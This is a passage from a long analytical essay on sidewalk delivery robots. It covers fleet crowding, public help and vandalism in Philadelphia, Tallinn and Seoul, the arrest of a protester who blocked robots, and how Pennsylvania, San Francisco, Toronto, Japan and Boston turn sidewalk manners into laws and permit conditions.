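The Coco robots that bunched together in Chicago on 31 August 2026 were also in Lincoln Park. A runner filmed them and captioned the video "run route was crowded this morning". CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) described residents' frustration with traffic jams on sidewalks. The cluster was brief, but some residents had been complaining about crowding since at least the previous December.

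ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) carried Coco's full statement. The company apologized for the error that had rerouted several robots at once, and said it had cleared them within minutes, fixed the routing behavior and "added safeguards to prevent it from recurring". It didn't describe the safeguards or explain why the robots had all changed course together.

One plausible cause of such a cluster is the software and information that robots in a fleet share. Coco stores the hazards its robots find so that its other robots can use the information, according to Gioino. Jones (2026) reports in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* that the company also tracks congested areas in real time. Sharing is normally helpful, but if ten robots receive the same report of a blocked path at the same moment, their software may well send them all on the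 same detour, whereas ten pedestrians would probably notice the blockage at different times and choose different ways around it.

### Limits for a whole fleet

A row of waiting robots can break a norm even if each robot complies with it. The Neubie is 0.67 m long and 0.56 m wide. Suppose that robots of this size wait in single file against one edge of a sidewalk 1.83 m (72 inches) wide, with half a meter between them. Each leaves 1.27 m clear, enough for a wheelchair. The length of the row is:

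length = 0.67n + 0.5(n − 1), where n is the number of robots

| Robots waiting | Length of the row | Time to walk past at 1.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 m | 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | 3.0 m | 2.3 seconds |
| 5 | 5.4 m | 4.1 seconds |
| 10 | 11.2 m | 8.6 seconds |

Two wheelchairs side by side need at least 1.52 m, so they can't pass each other anywhere along the row. Beside a single robot this hardly matters, because one person can pause while the other comes through. Beside ten robots, they may meet in the middle, and one then has to back up more than 5 m. Checking the clear width beside each robot would not reveal this problem, because no individual robot has stopped in the wrong place.

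Wider spacing doesn't solve this. Gaps of 1.5 m might give people room to step aside, but they would stretch the row of ten to about 20 m. Limiting the number of waiting robots is simpler. The dispatch software could allow two outside any restaurant and hold the others elsewhere. A city could also write a limit into a company's permit.

Spacing is more useful for moving robots. A station that released one robot every 30 seconds would put them about 39 m apart at walking pace, and the tenth would leave only four and a half minutes after the first. But a one-minute red light could bring two or three of them together again, and if the robots all changed route at once, they could lose their spacing entirely.

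The company could discourage crowding with a cost function, as a planner does for personal space. Suppose ten robots can each take a main street in 240 seconds or a side street in 300. With no penalty for crowding, all ten take the main street. If each route instead carries a 30-second penalty for every robot already assigned to it, and a central program assigns the robots one at a time, six take the main street and four take the side street.

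If the robots choose at the same time, however, the penalty doesn't spread them out. Both streets are still empty when each robot compares them, so all ten pick the main street. At the next update the main street is crowded and the side street is empty, so all ten may switch. Robots programmed to avoid crowds can therefore still move together unless something makes them choose in turn.

A central program can do this only for the robots it controls. Coco and Serve both operate in Chicago. If each company allowed two robots outside the same restaurant, four could wait there without either company exceeding its limit.

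## How people treat the robots: help, obstruction and vandalism

People pat delivery robots, open them, push them out of snowdrifts, sit on them and occasionally kick them over, which they would rarely do to a stranger. The robots' behavior on the sidewalk may prompt some of this, but some would probably happen however well they behaved.

### What people do on the street

Many people ignore the robots. In Seoul's business district, Cheon and Shin saw almost nobody stop for them or show any interest in them. In the calmer district on the edge of the city, office workers and residents sometimes paused to watch one go by. People in both districts kept a normal distance from each other but touched the robots freely, and some fiddled with the antennas. In the calmer district, passers-by casually opened the lids of robots waiting outside restaurants for orders.

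Cheon and Shin take this as a sign that there are no social norms yet for treating a robot. Few people would open a courier's bag while the courier was waiting for food. The people lifting the lids seem to have thought of the robot as something like a public mailbox, which anyone may try to open.

Delivery robots have had a rougher introduction in Philadelphia, where Avride's began delivering for Uber Eats in March 2026. *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes an hour that a reporter later spent watching one of them on a weekday afternoon. A man patted it and said, "I love you, man." A woman muttered that it was creepy. Then a large group of middle-school children surrounded it, shouting "clanker", a *Star Wars* term that has become a slur for robots and AI. The robot stopped and didn't move until a passer-by shooed the children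 away.

6abc's *Center City Philadelphia puts Uber's delivery bot to the test* describes one man pretending to kick a robot at a crossing while another sat on it, before the robot got away. Someone wrote "DESTROY ME PLZ" on a robot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026).

The first well-documented attack came 18 days after the launch. Around midnight on a Saturday, two hours after the robots were supposed to be off the streets, two people came across one by a parking garage. The first kick did little, but the second knocked it over. The pair then set it back on its wheels, as 6abc's *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* reports. Setting it upright suggests they weren't trying to destroy it or stop it from working.

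Avride called such behavior normal. In a statement quoted in BroBible's *Philadelphians Are Yet Again Beating Up Robots*, the company said that some people "test" a new robot by stepping in front of it, and that this is "a known and expected phase". If the company is right, the number of incidents per delivery should fall within months. But people in Seoul were opening lids after robots had been working there for more than a year, so at least the milder interference can continue after robots are no longer new.

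Unlike people who bother a robot to get a reaction, thieves want the robot or its cargo. In 2023, two men in Los Angeles tried to steal one of Serve's robots, and the company gave the police video from its cameras. A locked lid protects the food fairly well, but two people can carry a knee-high robot that weighs 35 kg.

### Freeing robots from the snow

Starship's robots have worked for years in Tallinn, where snow can trap a small wheeled vehicle. In *With a Little Help of Humans* (2022), Anna Dobrosovestnova and two colleagues studied how willing passers-by were to help stuck robots. They drew on street observations and notes on their own encounters, and analysed what people wrote on social media. People did free the robots, though they were neither paid nor customers. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence that people help than of how often they do.

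The robot can't tell its helper what is wrong, and the helper doesn't know whether a worker is already on the way. Even so, in her doctoral thesis on the Tallinn robots, *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) found that residents often saw the machines as purposeful and almost social, and took pride in them. Starship is an Estonian company, so people in Tallinn may be unusually ready to help. Dobrosovestnova calls for research with a wider range of social and economic groups.

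Her thesis describes three ways of seeing the help. It can be care, like helping a stranger whose car is stuck. It can be work, because it keeps a commercial service running. Or it can seem an unnecessary dependency, since a company that sends robots out in winter could make them cope with snow or collect them itself.

The objection that helping the robots is unpaid labor has some merit. If one delivery in 1,000 needed a push, and each push saved the company a half-hour trip by an employee, passers-by would have saved Starship 5,000 hours of paid work over the 10 million or so deliveries it had completed by April 2026. Each person would have given perhaps 20 seconds, too little to notice. They would also have risked a strained back or a fall on the ice, which an employer would normally have to insure against.

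Nobody has to help a stuck robot, and a person who frees one also clears the sidewalk for everyone else. People push strangers' cars out of the snow without asking whether the trip is for business. Whether the company plans on the help probably matters most. If it sends a worker to every stuck robot and a passer-by gets there first, the passer-by has done it a favor. But if it hires fewer workers because it expects passers-by to step in, it is relying on their labor and could reasonably be asked to pay for it, or at least to put a phone number on the robot and answer calls quickly.

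Help can also hide a design fault. Dobrosovestnova reports that developers change the robots in response to what happens on the street. But if somebody pushes a stuck robot free after ten seconds, the company's records may look the same as if it had got through the snow by itself. Similarly, a robot can get credit for avoiding a pedestrian who stepped aside.

### How often people damage the robots

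A handful of videos can't show how common such incidents are in Philadelphia. In May 2026, an Avride spokeswoman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the city had not had "an exceptional level" of vandalism compared with others. She gave no count for Philadelphia or the other cities.

Even a very low rate of vandalism would produce plenty of videos. If people damaged a robot on one delivery in 10,000, Starship's 10 million deliveries would have included 1,000 incidents. Someone who follows the news might conclude that the public hates the robots, even though such incidents were rare.

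The cost of vandalism depends on how bad the damage is. The Philadelphia Inquirer puts the price of an Avride robot at about $10,000. If vandals destroyed one robot per 10,000 deliveries, that would add $1 to the cost of each delivery. One per 1,000 would add $10, which few customers would pay to have a sandwich delivered. A robot that is kicked over and upright again a minute later costs far less, so a useful count would separate robots that were tipped over, damaged, wrecked or stolen.

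Incidents per thousand people passed would be a fairer measure of hostility towards robots than incidents per delivery, which are fine for working out costs. A robot that passes 500 people on a trip through Center City would be kicked 50 times as often per delivery as one that passes ten people in a suburb, even if the residents of both places were equally likely to kick a robot. A robot's cameras could supply a rough estimate of how many people it passes.

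Police records would probably miss many incidents. The Philadelphia police told the newspaper that they weren't investigating the kick or the sitting, though they said vandals could face a criminal mischief charge or a code violation, depending on the damage. The public knows about the kick only because a passing karaoke trolley had security cameras. The companies should have a better count, since they must find out why a robot has stopped or is lying on its side.

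Donald Hantula, a psychologist at Temple University in Philadelphia, also doubts that all of this vandalism is new. He told Billy Penn (2026), a local news site, that vandals would otherwise have targeted bus stops or street signs, and that the robots are "the new cool thing on the block". He didn't think the attacks were unique to Philadelphia either, despite the city's reputation. In 2015, somebody there tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a Canadian robot that had been hitchhiking across the United States, and people in the city still joke about it.

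### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania, was leaving a flu-shot appointment in Center City when she saw an Avride robot on the sidewalk and stood in front of it. She had been blocking the robots for months whenever she had time and had lost count of how often, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). She usually held a robot up for a few minutes, Sottile (2026) writes in CNN's *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*. This was the first time the police came.

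*Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (Tech Times UK, 2026) gives the police account of one arrest. A call about "criminal mischief involving a robot" brought officers to Filbert Street at about 1:16 p.m. They asked a woman there to step aside so that the robot could complete its delivery. She ignored several commands to move, and they arrested her and issued a criminal violation notice for disorderly conduct. The officers handcuffed her while a small crowd watched, according to Wilkins (2026) in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*.

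Marvin's account is much the same. She told PhillyVoice that she had been standing there for "quite a long time" when the officers approached. She disputes that they were entitled to arrest her.

She blocks the robots mainly because they take work from human couriers. In a radio interview that Wilkins quotes, she objected to the "ruthless way that rich corporations are casting aside human workers". She has also raised concerns about public space and privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* (2026). She once taught a course on freedom of expression and considers her protest protected by the First Amendment. Stopping a robot also gets people talking to her about automation, which she says is one of her aims. She told PhillyVoice that she takes care not to block pedestrians.

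She intends to fight the charge on First Amendment grounds and keep blocking robots. The case appeared unresolved at the start of November 2026.

Both sides have plausible arguments. Pennsylvania's disorderly conduct statute requires that a person intend to cause public inconvenience, annoyance or alarm, or recklessly risk it, and Marvin mainly inconvenienced a company and a customer waiting for lunch. The provision closest to her conduct covers creating a hazardous or physically offensive condition "by any act which serves no legitimate purpose of the actor". If the notice rests on that statute, her lawyer could argue that a protest is a legitimate purpose, and that a woman standing still with room to walk around her is not a hazard.

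But US courts have generally let the police remove people who physically obstruct traffic, whatever their message, and Pennsylvania law treats delivery robots much like pedestrians. Someone who blocked a human courier for "quite a long time" would get little sympathy. Marvin could have made the same argument with a sign, without stopping anything, though it would have reached fewer people.

The police didn't investigate the people who knocked a robot over in March, but they arrested Marvin, who by all these accounts didn't damage one. This may be because she was still there when the officers arrived and refused to do what they told her. If this is typical, open protesters are more likely to be punished than vandals, who leave before the police arrive.

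### Mischief, protest or punishment

Someone may block or kick a robot for at least three reasons. The act may be mischief, done for fun or for an audience. It may be a protest against a company using public space for its business. Or it may be informal punishment for something the robot did that people find rude, like glaring at a pedestrian who barged through a queue.

Anyone trying to build a well-behaved robot needs to know which of these is the most common, because only the last is a reaction to how the robot behaves.

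| | Mischief | Protest | Informal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A chance and an audience | Any robot, however it drives | A robot that has just got in the way |
| Likely form | Sitting, kicking, graffiti | Blocking, often with an explanation | A shove, a kick or an angry word |
| What would reduce it | Novelty wearing off | A change in the business or the law | Better driving |

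Marvin's blocking is a protest. She gives her reasons in public, stays to discuss them, and stops robots that have done nothing to her. Her main objection is to the robots' effect on couriers' jobs, so she would presumably block even one that behaved perfectly. The kick at midnight looks more like mischief, especially since the kickers picked the robot up again.

Good examples of punishment are harder to find. The best may be the English window cleaner who lightly kicked a robot for dawdling, a response that was immediate and roughly proportionate. In Philadelphia, Li Gordon-Washington reported that a robot had run over her foot and scratched her leg. She complained to officials but didn't retaliate. Jay Slater, another resident, predicted to The Philadelphia Inquirer that people would destroy a robot the first time one hurt somebody. There was no sign of widespread retaliation after Gordon-Washington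 was hurt, but her injury was fairly minor, so it hardly tests his prediction.

Lindsay Ouellette tried to separate some of these motives in an experiment for her doctoral dissertation at Temple University. According to Billy Penn, she set up situations where people might kick a robot. In some, the robot malfunctioned, which might make a kick seem deserved. In others, people stood to gain $100. Ouellette had expected the malfunction to provoke more aggression, but money was a much stronger motive.

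This counts somewhat against the idea that people mostly attack robots to punish them. However, people on the street aren't offered $100. The nearest equivalent is probably attention on social media, which Ouellette and Hantula both consider important, but it may not motivate people the way cash does. A malfunction in an experiment also inconveniences the participant very little, while someone who has missed a green light because a robot was sitting on the curb ramp has more reason to be angry. And people may kick more readily when a researcher has set up the situation, because they can assume the researcher doesn't mind.

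Ouellette also found that people were about as willing to harm a robot with human-like features as one without. Avride's robots have eyes that blink and wink, but the one at the parking garage was still harmed. Hantula advised letting the robots be "rectangles on wheels" rather than giving them human-like features.

The robots' own video could provide better evidence. A company could compare the minute before each attack with randomly chosen minutes from the same streets at the same times of day. If, for example, the robot had cut someone off or blocked the way in 30 percent of the minutes before an attack but only 5 percent of the others, that would be good evidence that the attacks were punishment. If the two figures were about the same, mischief or protest would be more likely, and interviews could help tell those two apart. If a software update makes the robots better at giving way, and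 attacks on them fall while damage to nearby bus shelters stays the same, the robots' behavior was probably part of the problem.

A kick is a poor way to enforce a norm, even when it is meant as punishment. The company gets a repair bill and perhaps a record of a sudden jolt, but neither shows which norm the robot broke. Unless someone reviews what happened just before the kick, the robot will do the same thing again.

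### A robot that always gives way

Marvin could stop a robot without touching it because its designers made it stop for people, and almost anyone else can do the same. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, made a similar argument about self-driving cars in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Pedestrians hesitate to step in front of a human driver, who might be drunk, distracted or aggressive. If they know that a car will always stop, they can step out whenever they like.

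In simplified form, a person has a reason to block a robot when:

g > p · L + q · F

Here g is what the person gains, such as fun, attention or making a point. The chance that the robot pushes on anyway is p, and L is the harm this would do to the person. The chance that somebody identifies the person afterwards is q, and F is the penalty they would then face. For a robot that always yields and keeps no video, p is zero and q is close to zero, so even a very small g is enough.

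The company could try to deter people from blocking the robot by having it edge forward until they move. But the harm a nudge could do varies enormously from one person to another. A nudge from a slow robot could knock over someone with a walking frame but wouldn't worry a healthy teenager, so it would do little to deter the people most likely to block the robot for fun. The robot also can't reliably tell who is refusing to move and who is unable to. Pedestrians can get hurt even when nobody intends the robot to push. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize* describes a Starship robot knocking someone over at Arizona State University.

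To raise the chance of catching vandals, a company has to record people and be willing to give the video to the police. This costs the company little because the robots already use cameras to find their way. But the cameras record everyone who walks past, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. One passer-by in Philadelphia called the machines "police surveillance bots". The Philadelphia Inquirer found no proof that the city's robots were working with the police, but noted that other companies had supplied footage. A company could limit the harm by overwriting its video every few minutes and saving it only if someone hits, tips or opens the robot. It would then keep footage of most vandals and few other people.

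Neither change would do much to deter someone like Marvin. She isn't trying to hide, so q doesn't matter to her. Her arrest brought her cause national coverage, and for a protester, a penalty can add to g. Recording her would also confirm one of her complaints about the robots.

In practice, a robot that always gives way may lose little time. If people blocked one delivery in 100 for ten minutes each, the average delay across all deliveries would be six seconds. Anyone could block a pedestrian too, but very few people do. A yielding robot depends on the same restraint that lets strangers share a sidewalk. That restraint could fail if many people came to think that the robots shouldn't be there. A dozen protesters taking turns outside one busy restaurant could stop its robot deliveries.

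A robot can also try to leave before trouble starts. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), by Dražen Brščić and three colleagues, describes a wheeled humanoid robot that patrolled a Japanese shopping mall and politely asked people to let it pass. Some children repeatedly blocked its way on purpose, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. The researchers built a statistical model of when this happened, using how long children had been with the robot, how busy the area was, and whether adults or children were nearby, with a height of 1.4 m as the rough dividing line.

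The robot combined this model with a simulation of how nearby pedestrians were likely to move. When it predicted a high risk of abuse, it headed for a busier area or toward taller people, who were often the children's parents. This reduced abuse in trials in the mall. The robot relied on adults to restrain the children, as the passer-by did in Philadelphia, so it didn't have to push or report anyone.

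For a follow-up study, *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children who had mistreated the robot. Most thought of it as human-like, and many had mistreated it to see how it would react or because they enjoyed doing so. This fits Ouellette's finding that human features don't protect a robot. It also suggests that dramatic reactions, such as an alarm or a pained voice, may encourage more mistreatment.

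A patrolling robot can go almost anywhere in a mall, but a delivery robot has to reach a particular address and often has only one sidewalk to use. Heading for a crowd would also put it in more people's way. A company that applied the same method to a whole city would soon have a map of where people kick its robots. It could then keep them away from those streets, and from groups of teenagers everywhere, most of whom would never have touched them. Residents of those streets would lose the service because of what a few neighbors did, and might never find out why.

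## Turning sidewalk manners into laws and permit conditions

Companies decide most of how a delivery robot behaves, including how much space it leaves when passing people and which streets it avoids. Lawmakers can make some of these decisions instead, but they first have to write down norms that pedestrians rarely need to state. The laws and permit conditions written so far use numbers, open-ended duties such as "yield", and limits on where or when a robot may operate, and most combine all three.

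### Numbers

A speed limit is easy to program and to check. Engineers can enter it in the robot's planner as a hard limit, and the robot's log shows whether it was exceeded. *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*, a part of San Francisco's Public Works Code in force since January 2018, sets the limit at 3 miles per hour, roughly walking pace. Pennsylvania allows 12 miles per hour on sidewalks.

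Suppose a robot and a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s approach each other from 10 m apart. They meet after 3.8 seconds if the robot travels at San Francisco's speed limit for robots, and after 1.5 seconds if it travels at Pennsylvania's. People use that time to work out who will move and to which side, so a speed limit helps people follow sidewalk manners as well as keeping them safe.

Weight matters too. Boston's guidance for companies, *Sidewalk delivery robots*, sets a limit of 150 pounds (68 kg) including cargo and a speed not "much faster" than 5 miles per hour. Pennsylvania allows 550 pounds (249 kg) before cargo. A robot at both of Pennsylvania's limits has about 21 times the kinetic energy of one at both of Boston's. The Canadian magazine Policy Options cites crash tests that found a 60 kg robot moving at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children. A robot at Pennsylvania's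 limits has about 13 times the kinetic energy of the one in those tests.

A limit doesn't change how robots behave if they already stay below it. Avride's robots in Philadelphia reach at most 5 miles per hour, which is below Pennsylvania's speed limit.

A numeric limit can also measure the wrong thing, such as the width of the sidewalk instead of the space left beside the robot. San Francisco accepts sidewalks with an effective width of six feet (1.83 m), but a wheelchair couldn't get past a Starship robot in the middle of one, and the city's section on delivery robots doesn't require them to keep to one side. Pennsylvania allows robots up to 32 inches wide, so a sidewalk would have to be at least 68 inches (1.73 m) wide to leave 36 inches clear beside one. The state's operating rules set no minimum sidewalk width.

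Limits on fleet size deal with crowding. San Francisco allows three robots per company and nine citywide. Three robots are too few to run much of a delivery business, but the city's permits cover only testing.

### Open duties

A broadly worded duty can cover situations that lawmakers didn't foresee. For example, a rule against unreasonable interference applies to a robot that drives through a queue or parks across a shop door. But a company can't test its software against the word "unreasonable", and a police officer may read it differently from a judge.

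Ontario proposed a duty to yield in 2021 as part of a trial of sidewalk robots. In the City of Toronto's *Automated Micro-Utility Device Oversight and Regulations* (2021), councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam listed the province's terms and wrote "no details on how" after the duty to yield.

People have long lived with vague duties because each person interprets them on the spot and others object if the interpretation is selfish. A delivery company has to interpret "yield" before the robot sets out, when its engineers decide how much clearance it should leave and how long it should wait. The whole fleet then follows that interpretation, and pedestrians learn about it only by meeting the robots. A city could require companies to submit these settings with their permit applications. Officials could then object to specific settings, though they would need someone who understood them.

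### Limits on place and time

Companies already map where their robots may drive, so they can easily exclude any street a city forbids. San Francisco confines testing to districts zoned for production and repair, and excludes streets with many serious traffic injuries. These limits keep the robots away from most crowds, so the tests provide little evidence of how the robots behave in crowds.

Boston would keep robots off the streets between midnight and 5 a.m. and during parades and road races. Such limits work well for predictable problems, though someone has to keep the map and calendar up to date.

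Time limits on stopping are less useful. In November 2026, Miami-Dade County, Florida, considered a rule that would have let a robot idle on a sidewalk for up to 30 minutes, or longer during a delivery, according to Hits 97.3's *Miami-Dade Delivery Robots Could Soon Face New Speed Limits and Fines!* (2026). That might clear away abandoned robots, but it wouldn't help a wheelchair user who needs a curb ramp before the light changes. The delivery exception might also cover robots waiting outside a restaurant for food, the ones Chicago residents complained about.

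### Five sets of rules

Pennsylvania's law, Act 106 of 2020, has two phases for robots. In the first, an operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. In the second, the company may supervise it from a distance. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Insurance and liability* (2026) requires at least $100,000 of liability coverage per incident.

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act, effective April 2023, to create a category for remotely operated small vehicles. These may be up to 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high. A company doesn't need a permit to operate them, but it must notify the prefecture's public safety commission before it starts.

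| | Pennsylvania (2020) | San Francisco (2017) | Toronto (2021) | Japan (2023) | Boston (as of August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Pedestrian | Device on a test permit | Banned device | Separate category under pedestrian rules | Device in a city trial |
| Sidewalk speed | 12 mph | 3 mph | Not applicable | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | About 5 mph |
| Weight | 550 lb without cargo | No limit | Not applicable | No limit | 150 lb with cargo |
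| Duty to pedestrians | Yield or safely go around | Yield | Stay off sidewalks | Give way if it would obstruct them | Extra caution near schools and senior housing |
| Human supervision | Within 30 feet, later remote | Within 30 feet | Not applicable | Remote | Company must be able to halt and remove robots |
| Insurance | $100,000 per incident | Required, no minimum | Not applicable | No minimum in the traffic act | Required, no minimum given |
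| Local power to refuse | Only where a city finds a hazard | Yes | Yes, on sidewalks | No permit to refuse, but the commission can act on breaches | Yes |

San Francisco forbids sidewalk robots from making ordinary deliveries, but a company can test them for 180 days and apply for two 90-day extensions. The city was still using a permit form dated January 2025, San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Device (ADD) on Sidewalks* (2025). Journalists often call these rules a ban. Kingson (2021) does so in *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*, but notes an exception for a test of Serve, then a project of the delivery company Postmates.

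Toronto's ban covers more than delivery robots. Toronto Municipal Code's *Footpaths, Pedestrian Ways, Bicycle Paths, Bicycle Lanes and Cycle Tracks* (2025) defines a "micro-utility device" as anything with a motor that is automated or remotely controlled and "transports itself and/or conducts tasks", as long as it carries no passengers. The definition sets no minimum size, so a literal reading would include a radio-controlled toy car. It also appears to include gita, a suitcase-sized robot that follows its owner and could carry shopping for someone who can't.

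The University of Toronto Robotics Institute and AGE-WELL (2021), a research network on technology and aging, objected in a letter to the council that the motion would ban these devices "under any conditions". A ban is the easiest rule to write and enforce, but lawmakers still have to define what they are banning, and a definition broad enough to cover every delivery robot will probably also cover some machines they would have welcomed.

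### When a robot counts as a pedestrian

Pennsylvania's vehicle code classes delivery robots as pedestrians. *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), a bulletin from the state's transport department (PennDOT), lists three kinds of pedestrian: a person on foot, a person with a mobility disability using a wheelchair or similar device, and a personal delivery device. A delivery robot is therefore not a vehicle and needs no title or registration.

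Lawmakers classify delivery robots as pedestrians because this gives the robots a ready-made set of traffic rules. The robots may use sidewalks and crosswalks and must obey pedestrian signals. The list of pedestrian rules on the legal website Justia also includes rights of way in crosswalks and on sidewalks, so a driver who has to stop for a person in a crosswalk presumably has to stop for a robot too. Some of the other rules on the list, such as the one on walking under the influence of alcohol, are irrelevant to robots.

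Robots and people don't have equal status, however. PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* describes robots as having the same rights as pedestrians but requires them to yield to human pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas. The company and its operators bear the legal duties. Japan gets much the same result by putting robots in a separate category and applying pedestrian rules to them.

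Pedestrian law includes few rules about how close to pass a stranger or where to stand while waiting, and it is sufficient because people also follow unwritten norms. When lawmakers class a robot as a pedestrian, they apply only the written rules to it. They then have to write the missing norms as rules one by one, and Pennsylvania included only a few.

The duty to yield to pedestrians also has a gap, because it applies only in pedestrian areas. Section 8516 of the vehicle code, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, directs companies to use the shoulder of a road first, where one is available and practicable, and a pedestrian area second. On a shoulder, a robot may travel at up to 25 miles per hour, and a person walking there because there is no sidewalk would have to rely on more general rules. This matters less in central Philadelphia, where most streets have sidewalks, than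 on suburban roads.

### What cities can no longer decide

Pennsylvania state law overrides most local regulation of delivery robots. Under Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Local regulation* (2020), a municipality may ban robots from a road or sidewalk if it consults the company and finds that they would be a hazard there. It may also allow them on some faster roads and enforce the state's rules, but otherwise it "may not regulate the operation" of a robot. The company has to give 30 days' notice before it starts operating.

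This leaves cities with few options short of a ban. Philadelphia apparently couldn't copy Boston's terms by limiting robots to 5 miles per hour, starting with 12 of them or ending their operation at midnight. It could close a particular sidewalk to robots, but only if it found a hazard. A city could make that case for a narrow sidewalk beside fast traffic. It would have more trouble with robots that crowd a restaurant entrance or cut through queues, because those are breaches of manners rather than safety problems.

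The law also restricts the state. PennDOT can require a new company's operators to stay within 30 feet of their robots for at most 180 days, unless the company agrees to a longer period. But under the statute, PennDOT can approve remote supervision only if the company has shown that it operates safely. It's unclear what should happen to a company that hasn't shown this after 180 days. PennDOT describes the change to remote supervision as automatic, though it can suspend or revoke a company's authorization.

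Companies with a good record elsewhere can skip the first phase. By October 2025, Avride was in the second phase in Philadelphia, about five months before its robots began delivering for Uber Eats there. No handler had to be nearby when schoolchildren surrounded one of the robots.

An earlier draft of the law, *Pennsylvania 2019 SB1199 Amended* on LegiScan, would have left more to cities by requiring compliance with all municipal ordinances consistent with the act. According to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*, the final version passed mostly on Republican votes and became law without the governor's signature. Delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx had promoted laws of this kind, and the opposition came largely from pedestrian and accessibility advocates and the Teamsters union.

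Under Ontario's 2021 proposal, by contrast, municipalities would have had to opt in before any robot could operate. But Toronto's authority depends on whether the machine is on the sidewalk or the street. When the province approved tests on city streets of automated delivery vehicles made by Magna, a car-parts company, the City of Toronto (2025) noted that it had "no regulatory authority" over the trial, and its staff could only send comments.

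Sidewalks differ so much that it matters which level of government sets the rules. A state legislature can reasonably decide what brakes and lights a robot needs, but it doesn't know which corner has only one curb ramp or where parents gather after school. A city may already have complaints on file about both.

### One duty to yield, tested on three encounters

Pennsylvania requires a company to "yield the right-of-way, or safely navigate around" pedestrians and cyclists in a pedestrian area. The second option is necessary because a robot that could only yield might have to wait for someone looking in a shop window to leave. PennDOT's summary for applicants omits this option, which makes the duty look stricter than it is.

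Suppose a pedestrian sees a robot 10 m away and moves to the edge of the sidewalk, and the robot drives past without slowing. On the wording alone, the company would probably win by arguing that the robot had nobody to yield to, since their paths no longer crossed, and that it went around the person safely.

But the duty is supposed to give the pedestrian priority, and this pedestrian gave it up. A robot that never slowed or turned, like the one in the gymnasium experiment, would arguably break the duty even if every pedestrian moved aside in time. The text doesn't specify how early a robot must start to give way, or whether someone who steps aside has waived their right. A more exact rule would require the robot to slow or turn early enough to leave a set amount of room for a pedestrian who keeps walking normally.

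In 2019, before the law existed, Emily Ackerman encountered a robot stopped on a curb ramp in Pittsburgh. Under the law, she would count as a pedestrian, and the ramp would very likely count as part of a pedestrian area. It is less clear whether the robot yielded. In traffic, yielding usually means holding back so that someone else can go first, and a stopped robot is holding back. The company could also argue that a person who got past the robot had been able to proceed.

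The better reading is that a robot standing in the right of way has not given it to anyone. A court might well agree, but the text doesn't require it to. The earlier draft was clearer. It would have obliged robots to "yield or clear the right-of-way" and to "refrain from unreasonably interfering with traffic, including pedestrians", but Section 8516 contains neither phrase. Blocking the only nearby way out of a road would be a plain case of unreasonable interference under that draft.

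A rule about where robots may stop works better here than any open-ended duty. A city or state could forbid robots to stop on a curb ramp, or in the space behind the ramp that a wheelchair needs, except to avoid a collision. A passer-by could then photograph a violation.

The robots in Seoul played a recorded request to let them pass. If a Pennsylvania robot did this and then waited until the way was clear, it would seem to comply with the state's law, because it would only be asking for priority, as people do when they say "excuse me." But if most pedestrians obey the recording, the robot will regularly go first, even though the law was meant to give pedestrians priority. The law doesn't limit how often or how loudly a robot may ask.

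San Francisco requires robots to emit a warning noise loud enough for nearby pedestrians and cyclists to hear, and Ontario proposed mandatory audible signals. These sounds can alert blind pedestrians to a robot they might not otherwise notice. However, people may take a warning as a request to get out of the way, as the shop owner in Seoul did with a horn. A rule could let a robot announce itself freely but allow it to ask someone to move only after it has stopped and found no other route.

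The duty is still useful because it would clearly forbid a robot from pushing through a group or making someone jump aside, and it gives an injured person a rule to cite in court. But it works much better for collisions and near-collisions than for everyday encounters, in which nobody is hurt and the pedestrian does most of the adjusting.

### Technical standards

A technical standard could fill some of the gaps in these laws. Experts from companies, governments and universities develop a standard by agreeing on definitions and test methods. Lawmakers can then require robots to meet it instead of writing the details into a statute.

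The main attempt to standardize how robots behave on sidewalks is ISO 4448, a series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on public-area mobile robots. It covers how delivery robots and other ground robots that work among the public use sidewalks and curbs. ISO published the first part, an overview that gave cities a common vocabulary, in 2024. The overview is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements for conduct that a robot could pass or fail. Further parts were to cover subjects such as behavior around pedestrians and the signals robots give, but they were still in preparation when the overview came out.

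Japan's industry has gone further. The Robot Delivery Association, whose members include robot makers and delivery companies, has written its own safety standards and checks models against them. This is quicker than waiting for an international committee, but it means companies help write the standards used to check their own robots.

Standards for brakes, lights, emergency stops and the format of incident reports don't need to vary between Boston and Osaka. A minimum passing distance is harder to standardize, because it depends on how crowded the sidewalk is and what people there are used to. But a committee that chose a figure would at least have to publish it, and disability groups could argue for a larger one.

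### Strict limits and the patchwork argument

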